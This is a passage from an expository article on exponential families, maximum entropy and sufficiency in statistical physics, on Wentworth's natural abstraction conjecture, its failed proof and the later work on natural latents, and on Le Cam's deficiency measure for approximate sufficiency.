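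Relative entropy can produce power laws, contrary to the post's main argument for other divergences, which is that power laws are common in nature and relative entropy never produces them. The Pareto distribution, with density θx^(−θ−1) for x above 1, is a power law, and we can write it as exp(−(θ+1)·log x + log θ), which is an exponential family with T(x) = log x. Relative entropy cannot produce a power law when T contains only powers of x.

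A commenter on the post asked which property of a real system should lead us to expect one of the new models, since many other distributions also have sufficient statistics. The author again pointed to power laws, and also to symmetries weaker than independence and physical systems for which the usual entropy seems inadequate. These may be reasons to consider dependent models, but they do not determine which f to use. In the carbon example, the mass of the sheet is consistent with every row of the table, so we would have to count the isotopes in individual cells to choose between the rows.

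## A gas at fixed temperature and maximum entropy

Physicists used exponential families before statisticians named them. In 1902, Josiah Willard Gibbs used the canonical distribution, an exponential family, to describe a gas in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature. Two separate arguments lead to this distribution. One selects the distribution with the greatest entropy among those with a given average energy. The other starts from sufficiency, as the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem does, and predates that theorem by ten years.

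### Jaynes's die

The physicist Edwin Jaynes illustrated the entropy argument with a die. Somebody throws it 10,000 times and tells us only that the average was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average about 3.5. Many distributions fit this report. For example, 4 and 5 could each come up half the time. Jaynes's rule is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

among those that fit. Entropy is zero if one outcome is certain and greatest if all outcomes are equally likely. In a passage from 1957 that Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, quotes, Jaynes called the resulting distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

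To find it, we add each constraint to the entropy with a Lagrange multiplier:

H(p) + λ₀(Σ pₖ − 1) + λ(Σ k·pₖ − 4.5).

Setting the derivative with respect to pₖ to zero gives

−log pₖ − 1 + λ₀ + λk = 0,

so pₖ is proportional to e^(λk). Each face is more likely than the one below it by the same factor. For an average of 4.5, λ must be about 0.371 and the factor about 1.449. The lecture slides *Maximum Entropy* list the probabilities:

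| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The entropy is 1.614, compared with 1.792 for a fair die and 0.693 for a die that shows only 4 and 5.

If we fix the averages of k statistics T(x) at the values t, the same calculation gives

p(x) = exp( λ·T(x) − A(λ) ),

which is an exponential family. Setting derivatives to zero finds only a candidate, but a short argument shows that it is the maximum. Let q be any other distribution with the same averages. The average of −log p(x) is A(λ) − λ·t under both p and q, so

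H(p) − H(q) = Σ q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) ).

The right side is the relative entropy of q to p, which is positive unless q = p.

If we instead minimize the relative entropy to a reference distribution r, as in the carbon example, the solution is r(x)·exp(λ·T(x) − A(λ)), with r in place of the factor h(x). When r is uniform, this is the same as maximizing entropy. With continuous data, maximizing −∫ p log p always uses a uniform reference density on whatever scale we choose for x. On the real line, fixing the mean and variance yields a normal distribution, so the laboratory that weighed a metal block could have obtained its normal model by fixing the mean at 5 and the variance at 2.8.

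### The canonical distribution

Now take a gas of N atoms in a rigid container whose walls conduct heat. A microstate x lists the positions and momenta of all the atoms, and E(x) is its energy. The gas exchanges energy with its surroundings, so its energy fluctuates around a fixed average. Maximizing entropy relative to a uniform density over positions and momenta gives

p(x) = e^(−βE(x)) / Z(β).

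Here β = 1/(kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The Lagrange multiplier λ is −β, and the normalizer Z is the partition function, as in the Ising model.

By the factorization theorem, the energy is sufficient for the inverse temperature β. Uffink and van Lith-van Dis (1998), in *Thermodynamic uncertainty relations*, point out that once we know the energy, learning the exact microstate would give us no more information about the temperature.

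In an ideal gas, the atoms have only kinetic energy, and the total energy u has a density proportional to

u^(3N/2 − 1) · e^(−βu).

The first factor measures how many microstates have energy u. The average energy is 3N/(2β), and the standard deviation is √(2/(3N)) times the average. This ratio is 26 per cent for ten atoms and about 8 parts in a trillion for 10²² atoms.

For a large gas, it therefore hardly matters whether we fix the energy or only its average. The two methods give the same entropy per particle in the limit of many particles. Cosma Shalizi's notebook entry *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) explains that Gibbs fixed the average because a uniform distribution over the microstates with one exact energy is awkward to calculate with.

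### Why energies nearly add

The exponential form also follows from counting microstates, by an argument that Shalizi traces back to Boltzmann. Suppose a small system exchanges energy with a much larger environment, and together they have a fixed energy E. If all microstates of the whole are equally likely, the probability of a system microstate with energy ε is proportional to the number of environment microstates with energy E − ε. Write S for the logarithm of this number. When ε is small compared with E,

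S(E − ε) ≈ S(E) − ε·S′(E),

so the probability is proportional to e^(−βε), with β = S′(E).

We can check the approximation with an environment of 1,000 ideal gas atoms that share 1,000 units of energy. Moving 5 units to the system reduces the number of environment microstates by a factor of about 1,830, and the exponential formula gives 1,800. With ten atoms that share ten units, moving 5 units reduces the number by a factor of 16,384, but the formula gives only 1,097.

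This argument assumes that the energy of the whole is the sum of the energies of its parts. For two parts in contact, Maroney (2007), in *The Physical Basis of the Gibbs-von Neumann entropy*, writes the total energy as H₁ + H₂ + V₁₂, where V₁₂ is their interaction energy. If V₁₂ is zero and the whole has a canonical distribution, the parts are independent and each has a canonical distribution with the same β.

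If forces act only over short distances, V₁₂ comes from the particles near the boundary, whose share of the total shrinks as the system grows. Cutting a 10 × 10 Ising grid in half separates 10 of its 180 neighbouring pairs, or 5.6 per cent. Cutting a 100 × 100 grid in half separates 100 of 19,800, or 0.5 per cent. In a cube of 10²² particles that interact only with their nearest neighbours, the share would be about one in 65 million. But if every pair of 10,000 spins interacts, cutting the system in half separates about half of the pairs, and that share stays near half as more spins are added.

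Tisza and Quay, in *Statistical Thermodynamics* (1957), accordingly treat very small systems, such as droplets, and very large ones, such as stars, as exceptions to their postulates. Much of a droplet is close to its surface. In a star, gravity acts between all parts, so doubling the mass at the same density multiplies the gravitational energy by about 3.2 instead of 2.

V₁₂ cannot be exactly zero while the parts exchange energy. Energies can also be additive without being independent. For example, the energies of the two halves of an Ising grid are correlated because neighbouring spins influence each other even across a thin boundary.

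### Szilard and Mandelbrot

In 1925, Leo Szilard derived the canonical distribution without counting microstates or maximizing entropy. Mandelbrot (1962), in *The Role of Sufficiency and of Estimation in Thermodynamics*, argues that Szilard had in effect co-invented sufficiency with Fisher, and had anticipated Darmois, Koopman and Pitman by showing that, under regularity conditions, only the canonical distribution has a single number as a sufficient statistic. (Poincaré had partly anticipated Szilard in turn.)

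Tisza and Quay state the premises of this approach as three postulates:

- The energy of a body in contact with a heat reservoir has a probability density that depends on the reservoir's temperature t.
- Once isolated, two bodies with the same energy and the same fixed properties, such as volume, are equivalent, whatever the temperatures of the reservoirs they touched before.
- When we combine bodies, their energies add and are statistically independent.

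The canonical form follows in a few lines, if the densities are differentiable and positive on the same interval at every temperature. Let two bodies take energies u₁ and u₂ from the same reservoir, and then isolate the pair. Since its behaviour can now depend only on the total energy, the way in which the bodies share this total carries no information about t. The total is therefore sufficient. If r₁ and r₂ are the log-likelihood ratios of the two energies at t against a reference temperature,

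r₁(u₁) + r₂(u₂) = R(u₁ + u₂)

for some function R. Differentiating in u₁ and in u₂ gives r₁′(u₁) = R′(u₁ + u₂) = r₂′(u₂). Since u₁ and u₂ can vary separately, both derivatives equal the same constant, which depends only on the temperatures. Each density therefore has the form

P(u; t) = g(u) · e^(−β(t)u) / Z(t).

The function g can differ between bodies, but β is the same for every body that touches the reservoir. Mandelbrot connects this with the zeroth law of thermodynamics, the principle that bodies in equilibrium with the same third body are in equilibrium with each other.

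The second postulate constrains the form of the distribution because it requires the total energy of a pair of bodies to be sufficient. If it applied only to a single body's energy, it would impose no constraint, because one number is always sufficient for itself. Koopman's theorem allows any continuous summary, while this argument assumes a sum but allows the bodies to differ. According to Uffink and van Lith-van Dis, Mandelbrot's own derivation requires sufficient estimators of β to depend on the energy alone, and then applies the theorem of Pitman and Koopman.

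An isolated body has a definite energy but no reservoir, so its temperature is not obvious. Mandelbrot treats it as a statistical estimate, imagining that the body took its energy from a reservoir and estimating that reservoir's β. For an ideal gas of N atoms with energy U, maximum likelihood gives β = 3N/(2U), while another common definition of temperature gives (3N − 2)/(2U). The two differ by 7 per cent for ten atoms and negligibly for a litre of air. Uffink and van Lith-van Dis report that such estimates typically converge for large systems with short-range forces. They also mention systems of magnetic moments for which two standard definitions can give temperatures of opposite sign, however large the system.

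In a second report under the same title, Tisza and Quay show that a body is a poor thermometer when its energy hardly fluctuates. The standard error of the estimated β is roughly one divided by the standard deviation of the energy. Near absolute zero, the energy of most bodies barely changes with temperature, so measuring it gives little information about the reservoir's temperature.

### What each argument assumes

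The maximum entropy argument requires a list of microstates, a reference distribution over them and a choice of statistics. The argument from Szilard and Mandelbrot requires none of these, because it works directly with the energies of whole bodies. It also gives a physical reason for using energy as the summary, whereas the maximum entropy argument uses energy because we chose to constrain it. But the Szilard and Mandelbrot argument does not determine g(u), which we have to measure or calculate from atomic physics.

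The classical theorem differs from maximum entropy in a similar way. In the theorem, we assume a summary that loses no information and conclude that the distribution has exponential form. Maximum entropy produces an exponential family from any constraints we choose, and the constrained statistics are sufficient within that family by construction. They may not be sufficient for the process that generated the data.

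Suppose a thousand readings come from a Cauchy distribution with an unknown peak. If we constrain the mean and variance to their sample values, the maximum-entropy distribution is normal, and for a normal distribution the sum and the sum of squares are sufficient. But for the Cauchy readings these sums lose information about the peak, and by the classical theorem so would any other short smooth summary.

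Shalizi notes that one can obtain any density by constraining the average of its logarithm, but that this generally gives the wrong family. For example, fixing the average of log(1 + x²) at log 4 gives the Cauchy density with its peak at zero. Other values of the average give densities proportional to (1 + x²)^(−m), which all peak at zero and differ only in their tails, so we cannot locate the peak of a shifted Cauchy distribution from the sum of log(1 + x²).

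### Objections and replies

Jaynes offered maximum entropy as a general rule of inference. Shalizi accepts it in equilibrium physics but rejects the general rule. Someone who throws a die can record every result. If we constrain all six frequencies, the maximum entropy distribution repeats them. Keeping only the average discards data, which we can justify only by assuming that the average is sufficient. In physics, however, we usually have only a few bulk measurements and cannot observe the individual molecules.

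The rule also treats sample averages as exact expected values. The slides justify this by assuming a very large number of throws. After a single throw that shows a 6, the average is 6, and the rule gives probability one to a 6 on every later throw. We can partly answer this objection by assuming that the exponential family is the right model. Maximum likelihood then sets the same averages equal to their expected values, so we can treat the result as an ordinary estimate with a standard error. After 10,000 throws, the standard error of the die's average is about 0.015.

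Even then, the expected value may be far from anything the model typically produces. Shalizi's example is exponential random graph models, whose distributions often have two peaks. A model fitted to a network with 50 ties might produce about 10 ties half the time and about 90 the other half. The average matches the observation, but the model would almost never generate the network we observed. Shalizi credits Jaynes with recognizing that one should test maximum entropy models against data, but thinks the tests are inconsistent with Jaynes's Bayesian views and don't justify the general rule.

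A better mathematical defence applies only in special circumstances. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (Balsubramani, 2024) reproduces a calculation by Boltzmann showing that the number of sequences of n throws with given frequencies is roughly e^(nH), where H is the entropy of the frequencies. Among sequences of 10,000 throws that average 4.5, those with the maximum entropy frequencies outnumber those split evenly between 4s and 5s by a factor of about 10³⁹⁹⁰. So if a fair die happened to average 4.5 over that many throws, its frequencies would almost certainly be close to the table above.

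This result describes the throws that have already happened. The next throw of a fair die would still show a 6 with probability 1/6, not 0.347. A fair die has a chance of less than 10⁻⁷⁷⁰ of averaging 4.5 or more in 10,000 throws, so in practice we would conclude that the die is loaded, though we could not work out how from Boltzmann's calculation. The calculation applies directly to an isolated gas, whose molecules share a fixed total energy. Nearly all ways of sharing that energy give each molecule the canonical distribution. Shalizi therefore regards maximum entropy as a short-cut for exact probability calculations of this kind.

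Another objection is that the result depends on the reference distribution. Suppose we know the average kinetic energy of an atom. Maximizing entropy relative to a uniform density over momenta implies that 4.0 per cent of atoms have less than a tenth of the average energy. If we instead use a uniform density over energies, with the same average energy, the figure is 9.5 per cent. For a gas, the laws of motion support using momenta because they preserve volume in the space of positions and momenta, and experiments agree with the resulting distribution.

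Outside physics, there may be no such law. Williamson replies that we should treat the possibilities our language can express as basic. Languages develop to represent the world efficiently, so their categories contain some implicit evidence about it. Williamson concedes that this creates a technical problem, because a realistic language can express infinitely many possibilities. He extends the entropy rule to such logical languages. But if two languages divide up the possibilities differently, the rule can still give different answers to the same question.

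### Which laws carry over

*Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* examines how much of thermodynamics depends only on the algebraic form of an exponential family. In any such family, as in the Ising model, the first derivatives of log Z are the averages of the statistics, and the second derivatives are their variances and covariances. The variance of Jaynes's die is about 2.3, so raising λ by 0.01 raises its average by about 0.023. For a gas, the same relation gives the heat capacity as the variance of the energy divided by kT². The paper defines temperature as 1/λ, and λ is −β, so its formula makes heat capacity negative.

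If we raise the average of a statistic slightly, the entropy changes by −λ times the increase. For the die, an increase of 0.023 lowers the entropy by about 0.0085. For a gas at fixed volume, this is Clausius's relation between heat and entropy, in which adding a small amount of heat Q raises the entropy by βQ, in units of k.

Free energy also generalizes to other exponential families. In units of kT, it is βU − H for the gas, where U is the average energy, and −λ·t − H for a general family. At given parameter values, the exponential family distribution has the lowest free energy, −log Z. Any other distribution's free energy exceeds this minimum by its relative entropy to the exponential family distribution. At the parameter value of Jaynes's die, a fair die's free energy exceeds the minimum by 0.193.

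If we suddenly change the parameter from λ₀ to λ₁, an equation named after the physicist Christopher Jarzynski holds for any exponential family:

Z(λ₁)/Z(λ₀) = average of exp( (λ₁ − λ₀)·T(x) ).

The average in this equation is over the distribution before the change. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* instead averages over the reference distribution, which is correct only if λ₀ is zero. For the die, if λ goes from 0.371 to 0, the left side is 0.225, but averaging over the reference distribution, a fair die, gives 0.331.

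Other laws need more than the exponential form. In the equipartition theorem, each momentum coordinate of an atom contributes kT/2 to the average energy, which requires the energy to be quadratic in the coordinates. Kinetic energy is quadratic at ordinary speeds. For particles near the speed of light, energy is proportional to the size of the momentum, and the average per particle is 3kT instead of 3kT/2.

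The third law requires entropy to approach a finite constant at absolute zero. The paper assumes this law rather than deriving it. The law holds for the die, because the probability of a 6 approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero as λ grows. It fails for the classical ideal gas, because the momenta are normally distributed and the entropy of a normal distribution goes to minus infinity as its variance shrinks to zero.

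The paper shows that the entropy of a Markov chain never decreases over time if the chain's equilibrium distribution is uniform. With any other equilibrium, entropy can fall, as it does when a hot gas cools in contact with cold surroundings. In that case, the relative entropy to the equilibrium distribution still cannot increase.

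## The attempt to apply the theorem to natural abstractions

A gas at a given temperature follows an exponential family, and nearly any prediction we can make about it requires only a few numbers, such as its energy and volume. Wentworth generalized the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem hoping to show that everyday concepts work in much the same way.

### The hypothesis

Suppose a steel gear turns at 10 radians per second. A patch of metal 2 centimetres from the axis then moves at 20 centimetres per second, and a patch 5 centimetres from the axis moves at 50. Dividing either patch's speed by its distance from the axis gives 10, so we can calculate the rotation speed from any patch. We can't calculate it from a single atom, because heat makes each atom vibrate about a thousand times as fast as the patch moves. But a speck of a tenth of a milligram contains about 10¹⁸ atoms, and their vibrations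 average out to less than a micrometre per second.

Jenner and colleagues use the gear to explain the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, physical systems have small high-level summaries, and many different cognitive systems learn to use the same ones because noise drowns out most details of a system before they can affect anything far away. A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair. The information that does travel far should be information that many parts of a system carry at once, like the rotation speed of the gear. But redundancy alone isn't enough to define a natural abstraction, since the rotation speed plus three times the temperature is just as redundant, yet only the two separate quantities count as natural under the hypothesis.

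The evidence that different learners arrive at the same concepts is mixed. People can often learn a concept from one or a few examples, which suggests that they were already close to having it. Neural networks trained separately often develop similar features, but several studies have also found features that appear in only one network. Wentworth works on the question because human concepts would be easier to find inside an AI system that shared them.

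### What exponential form would save

Wentworth conjectured that, given the value a of a natural abstraction, the low-level variables of a system have the distribution

P(x | a) = h(x) · exp( λ(a)·Σ fᵢ(xᵢ, x_pa(i)) − A(a) ).

The features fᵢ are local, since each depends only on one variable and its parents in the network. The distribution depends on the abstraction only through the multipliers λ(a). It has the maximum entropy, relative to h, among distributions with the same averages of the feature sums.

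For a chain of 100 binary variables and an abstraction with 1,000 possible values, a full probability table needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ numbers for each value of the abstraction. The chain structure alone reduces this to 199 per value, or 199,000 in total. If the distribution also has the conjectured form with a single feature sum, and h is a chain too, we can store the features and h once and add one multiplier per value, for a total of about 1,600 numbers.

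In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gave the generalized theorem as the reason to expect abstractions to use exponential families. An abstraction of a water bottle summarizes the few things about it that matter to people, much as a sufficient statistic summarizes measurements. If short summaries exist only for exponential families, then abstractions should use those families too. He added that the theorem raises, but does not answer, the question of why the constraints that matter in practice are nearly always on expected values.

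### Mixing along a chain

*Maxent and Abstractions* (2022) gives two arguments for the conjecture, both of which Wentworth describes as partial. The first builds on his Telephone Theorem.

A stove in a large room is surrounded by nested shells of air. It can affect a thermometer on the far wall only through every shell in turn, so each shell is a Markov blanket between the stove and everything farther out. The theorem states that P(X | Mₙ), the distribution of the stove's state X given the state Mₙ of the n-th shell, converges as n grows. This distribution contains everything that shell n reveals about the stove. The information about X can't increase from one shell to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so the losses must eventually become negligible. Lawrence Chan has written a formal proof.

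According to Wentworth's summary of the theorem, a chain in the limit either conserves information perfectly or loses it completely. Suppose the players pass on a yes or a no, and each mishears it with probability 0.1. After 20 players, the answer is right with probability 0.506, so almost nothing is left of the message. But if the error rate starts at 0.1 and halves with each player, the probability stays above 0.825 however long the line is, so some information survives even though every player might mishear.

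The telephone theorem does not limit how much information survives. In a game of telephone, if every player could repeat a whole book without a mistake, the last player would know the whole book. Chan, Jenner and Lang have criticized Wentworth for sometimes citing the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries at a distance.

The argument for maximum entropy starts with a single step of the chain. The distribution of X given Mₙ₊₁ is a weighted average of its distributions given the possible values of Mₙ. This averaging can't lower the entropy on average. Averaging is also linear, so Wentworth takes the quantities it can conserve to be expected values of functions of X. If the entropy rises as far as these conserved values allow, the limit is a maximum entropy distribution with constraints on expected values.

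Wentworth calls this argument hand-wavy, although he reports checking the result by computer on small systems. The unproved step is that the entropy reaches the maximum. He also points out that the argument treats distance as a single dimension, so it can't show that the features are sums of local terms.

Even if the entropy reaches its maximum, the number of features can be infinite. Suppose the first player whispers a number X, the second hears X plus Cauchy noise, and everyone after that repeats exactly what the second player heard. Only one number, m, is passed on, but the distribution of X given m contains the factor 1/(1 + (m − x)²), and no finite list of features f(x) produces this factor for every m. The maximum entropy description is still correct, but only because exact repetition conserves the expected value of every function of X, so the description has infinitely many constraints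 and doesn't simplify the distribution.

### Resampling

The second argument starts from redundancy. Gibbs sampling takes the state of a whole system, discards the value of one variable, and redraws it from its distribution given all the others, then repeats this with one variable after another. Any information about the starting state that survives must have been present in more than one variable, since otherwise the resampling would have erased it.

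Suppose we measure the gear's rotation speed at n patches, each with independent normal noise, and our prior uncertainty about the speed is as large as the noise. We redraw patches at random until we have redrawn each one ten times on average. Each redraw erases the patch's previous noise. The average reading then has a correlation with its starting value of 0.37 for ten patches and 0.99 for a thousand.

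Redrawing one variable at a time is a lenient test of redundancy. In a system of paired identical variables, this procedure preserves all the information, because each variable has an exact copy. Jenner and colleagues suggest redrawing several variables at once, so that only information present in many places is preserved.

Let F be the function of the starting state that resampling preserves for ever. Wentworth's argument has four steps:

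1. Given F, the final state factors over the same network as the original system.
2. F has far fewer dimensions than the system.
3. We can therefore treat F as the parameter θ and apply the generalized theorem, which gives the exponential form outside the exceptions.
4. Dropping the exceptions gives the conjectured form.

The first step fails for a single NAND gate. Let the inputs A and B be independent fair bits, so that the output is 0 only if both are 1. Start with both inputs at 0 and the output at 1. If we redraw the output, it is 1 again. If we redraw A, it becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. But while A is 1, B has to stay at 0, because the output is 1. Resampling thus preserves the output and visits the input pairs 00, 01 and 10 equally often. In the original network the inputs are independent. After resampling, each input is 1 a third of the time, but they are never both 1, so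 they are dependent. (The three variables still fit an undirected network in which all of them are neighbours, so this example does not rule out a weaker version of the claim.)

The third step also conflicts with the conditions of the theorem. If a finite system has positive density everywhere, we can get from any state to any other by changing one variable at a time. Any quantity that resampling preserves must then be the same for all states, so resampling preserves no information about the initial state, as the gear readings illustrate. The correlation of 0.99 also decays to zero if we resample for long enough. If resampling does exactly preserve a quantity F that differs between states, each value of F confines the system to a different set of states, but the theorem requires the support to be the same for every value of the parameter. For a finite system, therefore, either there is no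 exactly preserved abstraction to describe or the theorem doesn't apply.

An infinite system avoids this conflict. With infinitely many patches, redrawing some of them leaves the long-run average unchanged, and any finite group of patches can have the same support at every rotation speed. But *Maxent and Abstractions* observes that, once we allow approximation, the information that survives resampling may differ from the information that travels far along a chain. Its author had no efficient way to compute and compare the two in large systems.

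The fourth step, dropping the exceptions, can remove every factor that depends on θ. In the earlier chain of 1,000 variables with Cauchy noise, only the first factor depends on θ, and that factor is an exception.

### The proof fails

In March 2023, Jenner and colleagues reported that Wentworth had told them in private conversations that his proof of the factorization step in the resampling argument was wrong. He thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the whole statement was false, and had no further evidence for it in its stated form. It was now unclear how relevant, if at all, the generalized theorem was to abstraction.

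The theorem itself did not depend on this proof. The table lists the main steps of both arguments.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| What a distant shell reveals about the source converges | Proved |
| Mixing does not lower entropy on average | Proved |
| Entropy reaches the maximum that the conserved expected values allow | Conjectured, with checks on small systems |
| Information that travels far along a chain also survives resampling | Sketched, not formally proved |
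| The resampled state factors over the original network | False for a NAND gate |
| The preserved information has few dimensions | Assumed |
| A short summary implies exponential form outside the exceptions | Proved in the corrected version, with a fixed support |
| There are no exceptions | Assumed for convenience |

In discussions with Wentworth, Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, had found a further gap in the argument, and he published his criticism the same month. The generalized theorem requires a short summary of the data, but Wentworth's arguments provide at most a low-dimensional parameter. For example, suppose the readings from the gear's patches have Cauchy errors. With infinitely many patches, the readings determine the rotation speed exactly, and resampling preserves this single number. But summarizing the information about the speed in any n of the readings takes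 n numbers. Soares thought that assuming a short summary came close to assuming the conclusion, and that the interesting question was why such summaries exist so often.

Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and that he had repeatedly confused the size of the parameter with the size of the summary. Soares also objected that the results he had examined held only for infinitely many variables, and so did not apply to the finite number of windows or trees in the world. Wentworth later acknowledged that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations. Soares still considered the general direction promising and had independently pursued a similar idea.

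### The Lightcone Theorem

In May 2023, Wentworth published the Lightcone Theorem, which is exact for finite systems. It applies to a network of variables resampled over T steps. Each step redraws some of the variables, no two of them neighbours, based on the current values of their neighbours. Given the starting state, any groups of variables at least 2T apart in the network are independent at the end.

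The hourly cellar temperatures show why. In each step, influence can spread by at most one hour. After five steps, the temperatures in hours 50 and 60 both depend on the starting record, but the first also depends on random draws in hours 46 to 54 and the second on random draws in hours 56 to 64. They have no random draws in common, so they are independent given the starting record.

This replaces the infinite limit of the Telephone Theorem with a definite distance, but the starting state is as large as the system. To get a small summary, we would have to discard the part of the starting state that resampling erases, which is most of it. How to do this approximately was still an open problem.

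Wentworth also sketched a new way to derive an exponential form, in which a large system is divided into blocks separated by gaps of width 2T. A Gibbs sampler run backwards is still a Gibbs sampler, so the blocks of the starting state are independent given the final state. If the starting state also has a short summary of what it reveals about the final state, the theorem for independent variables suggests that this summary is a sum over blocks, with some exceptions.

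The sketch ignores the gaps. In a three-dimensional grid with blocks 980 sites wide and gaps 20 sites wide, the gaps contain about 6 per cent of the variables, but they may contain more than 6 per cent of the relevant information. Wentworth acknowledged that ignoring them was a loose step. He also wrote that he no longer expected the neater maximum entropy form from the year before to work.

Wentworth has similarly suggested that natural summaries in general approximately add up across the parts of a system, as energy does in a gas. If the parts are independent given the abstraction, their log-likelihoods add. But the log-likelihoods of independent Cauchy readings also add, and those readings have no short summary. Wentworth considers the mathematics unfinished because the approximation is very loose.

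### Natural latents

The later approach asks when one observer can translate a concept into another observer's terms. A latent variable is one that a model adds to explain the observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable Λ natural over the observations X₁, …, Xₙ if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation.** The observations are independent given Λ.
- **Redundancy.** Each observation alone determines Λ.

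Redundancy holds approximately if the entropy of Λ given any one observation is at most a small number ε. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium should approximately satisfy both conditions. We can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, distant chunks give almost no further information about each other.

Their main theorem states that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. In the two-chunk case, the mediating variable must contain all the information the chunks share. If each chunk reveals the temperature, for example, the mediating variable must reveal it too. Two natural latents over the same observations therefore determine each other.

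Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent variable that makes the two independent. If Alice's latent variable is natural, Bob's determines it, whichever one he uses. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once we know X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. So if every latent variable Bob could use determines Alice's, then X₁ and X₂ must each determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition.

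The theorems still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. In a worked example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. With a flat prior on the bias, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side was the majority in the first. The flips are independent given the bias, so the theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

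The majority is not a natural latent here, because even when we know which side came up more often, the two batches still share about 2.9 bits of information about how large the majority was. A finer latent, such as the bias rounded to the nearest hundredth, would leave less shared information unexplained, but the two batches would more often give different values for it. It can therefore be hard to satisfy both conditions well, even for a variable as simple as the bias of a coin.

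Natural latents don't always exist. Two observations have an exact natural latent only if some function of the first always equals some function of the second, and the observations are independent given that shared value. Two jointly normal observations with a correlation of 0.9 don't meet this condition. These can take any combination of values, so the two functions can always be equal only if both are constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves the observations correlated.

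Neither condition involves exponential families, and a natural latent can exist without a short sufficient statistic. Suppose an instrument with Cauchy errors measures a quantity known to be a multiple of 10. Two batches of 1,000 readings are independent given the quantity, and the median of either batch almost certainly rounds to the right multiple, so the quantity is very nearly a natural latent. But the family has infinite rank, so no smooth summary with fewer than 1,000 components is exactly sufficient for a batch. A sufficient statistic must preserve the relative likelihood of every pair of multiples, including those the data have practically ruled out, while redundancy only requires that we can identify the right multiple from either batch.

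An exponential family does not guarantee a natural latent. The distribution of a coin flip belongs to an exponential family, but one flip reveals little about the coin's bias. Wentworth and Lorell handle a similar problem with 1,000 die rolls by treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two observations, each of which gives a good estimate of the die's bias.

In *The Plan*, his annual research update, Wentworth (2025) describes natural latents as a major foothold on the problem of abstraction, but reports that his main focus is now finding the next one. He does not mention the generalized theorem, but two of the open problems he lists are ones that the maximum entropy form was supposed to help with. Natural latents indicate which information an abstraction should contain, but give much less guidance on how to represent it. They also don't provide an efficient way to sample a system's low-level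 details given its high-level description.

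## Cauchy samples and approximate sufficiency

Diaconis's second way around the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem was to accept a summary that keeps almost all the information in the data. For 100 Cauchy readings with an unknown peak θ, no exact summary is shorter than the sorted sample, but one number, the maximum likelihood estimate, is nearly enough for any decision about θ. To make "nearly enough" precise, we need to measure how much information a summary loses.

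### Deficiency

Lucien Le Cam introduced such a measure in the 1960s. He asked how well somebody who has only the summary could forge the data. With coin flips, putting the known number of heads in random order is a perfect forgery. In general, the forger may use any randomization K, meaning any rule that turns a summary into a random data set without using θ. If the summary has distribution P_θ and the data have distribution Q_θ, the deficiency of the summary relative to the data is

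δ(P, Q) = inf_K sup_θ ‖K P_θ − Q_θ‖.

K P_θ is the distribution of the forged data. The double bars stand for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. So δ is the best forgery's largest error over all θ. It lies between 0 and 1 and is zero for a sufficient statistic.

The definition also applies to experiments that are not summaries of each other. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) gives the example of a physicist who wants the half-life of carbon-14 and can either count the decays in two hours or time the first million decays. David Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if it was at least as good for every decision, but many pairs are not comparable under that definition. Deficiency gives a number for each direction, and the larger is the Le Cam distance.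 For a summary, only one direction matters, because we can always compute the summary from the data.

The deficiency δ limits how much worse our decisions can become when we keep only the summary. For any decision problem with losses between 0 and 1, and any procedure that uses the full data, someone with only the summary can simulate a data set and apply the same procedure to it. This raises the expected loss by at most δ at every θ. Le Cam also proved the converse. If, for every such problem and procedure, some procedure based on the summary has expected loss at most ε higher at every θ, then δ is at most ε. This equivalence is called the randomization criterion.

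*Complementary Information Sources* (2026) points out that errors add when we chain conversions. If we summarize a summary and each step has a deficiency of 0.01, the total deficiency is at most 0.02. Deficiency measures the loss at the worst θ, so measuring the loss under one fixed prior would give a different criterion.

### A hundred readings

The mean of 100 Cauchy readings has the same distribution as a single reading, so it is a poor summary. The median is much better. Each reading carries Fisher information of 1/2 about θ, for a total of 50, so the maximum likelihood estimate has a standard error of about 1/√50 ≈ 0.141. The median's standard error is about π/(2√100) ≈ 0.157, what maximum likelihood would achieve with 81 readings.

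Suppose we have kept only the maximum likelihood estimate, 5.08. To forge the sample, we simulate 100 readings from a Cauchy distribution centered at zero and shift them all by the same amount so that their maximum likelihood estimate becomes 5.08. The spacing of the forged readings has the right distribution, because that distribution does not depend on θ.

In real samples, the estimate tends to be closer to θ when the likelihood has a sharper peak, but forged samples lack this connection. Sharpness here is the size of the log-likelihood's second derivative at the estimate, and it can differ between samples with the same estimate. The readings 4, 5, 6 and the readings 4.5, 5, 5.5 both give an estimate of 5, but the second derivative there is −2 for the first sample and −3.92 for the second. With 100 readings, the sharpness averages about 50 and typically varies by 16 per cent. Under a normal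 approximation, the forgery's total variation error is then roughly 0.03. The error is the same for every θ and shrinks as 1/√n, so it is about 0.003 for 10,000 readings.

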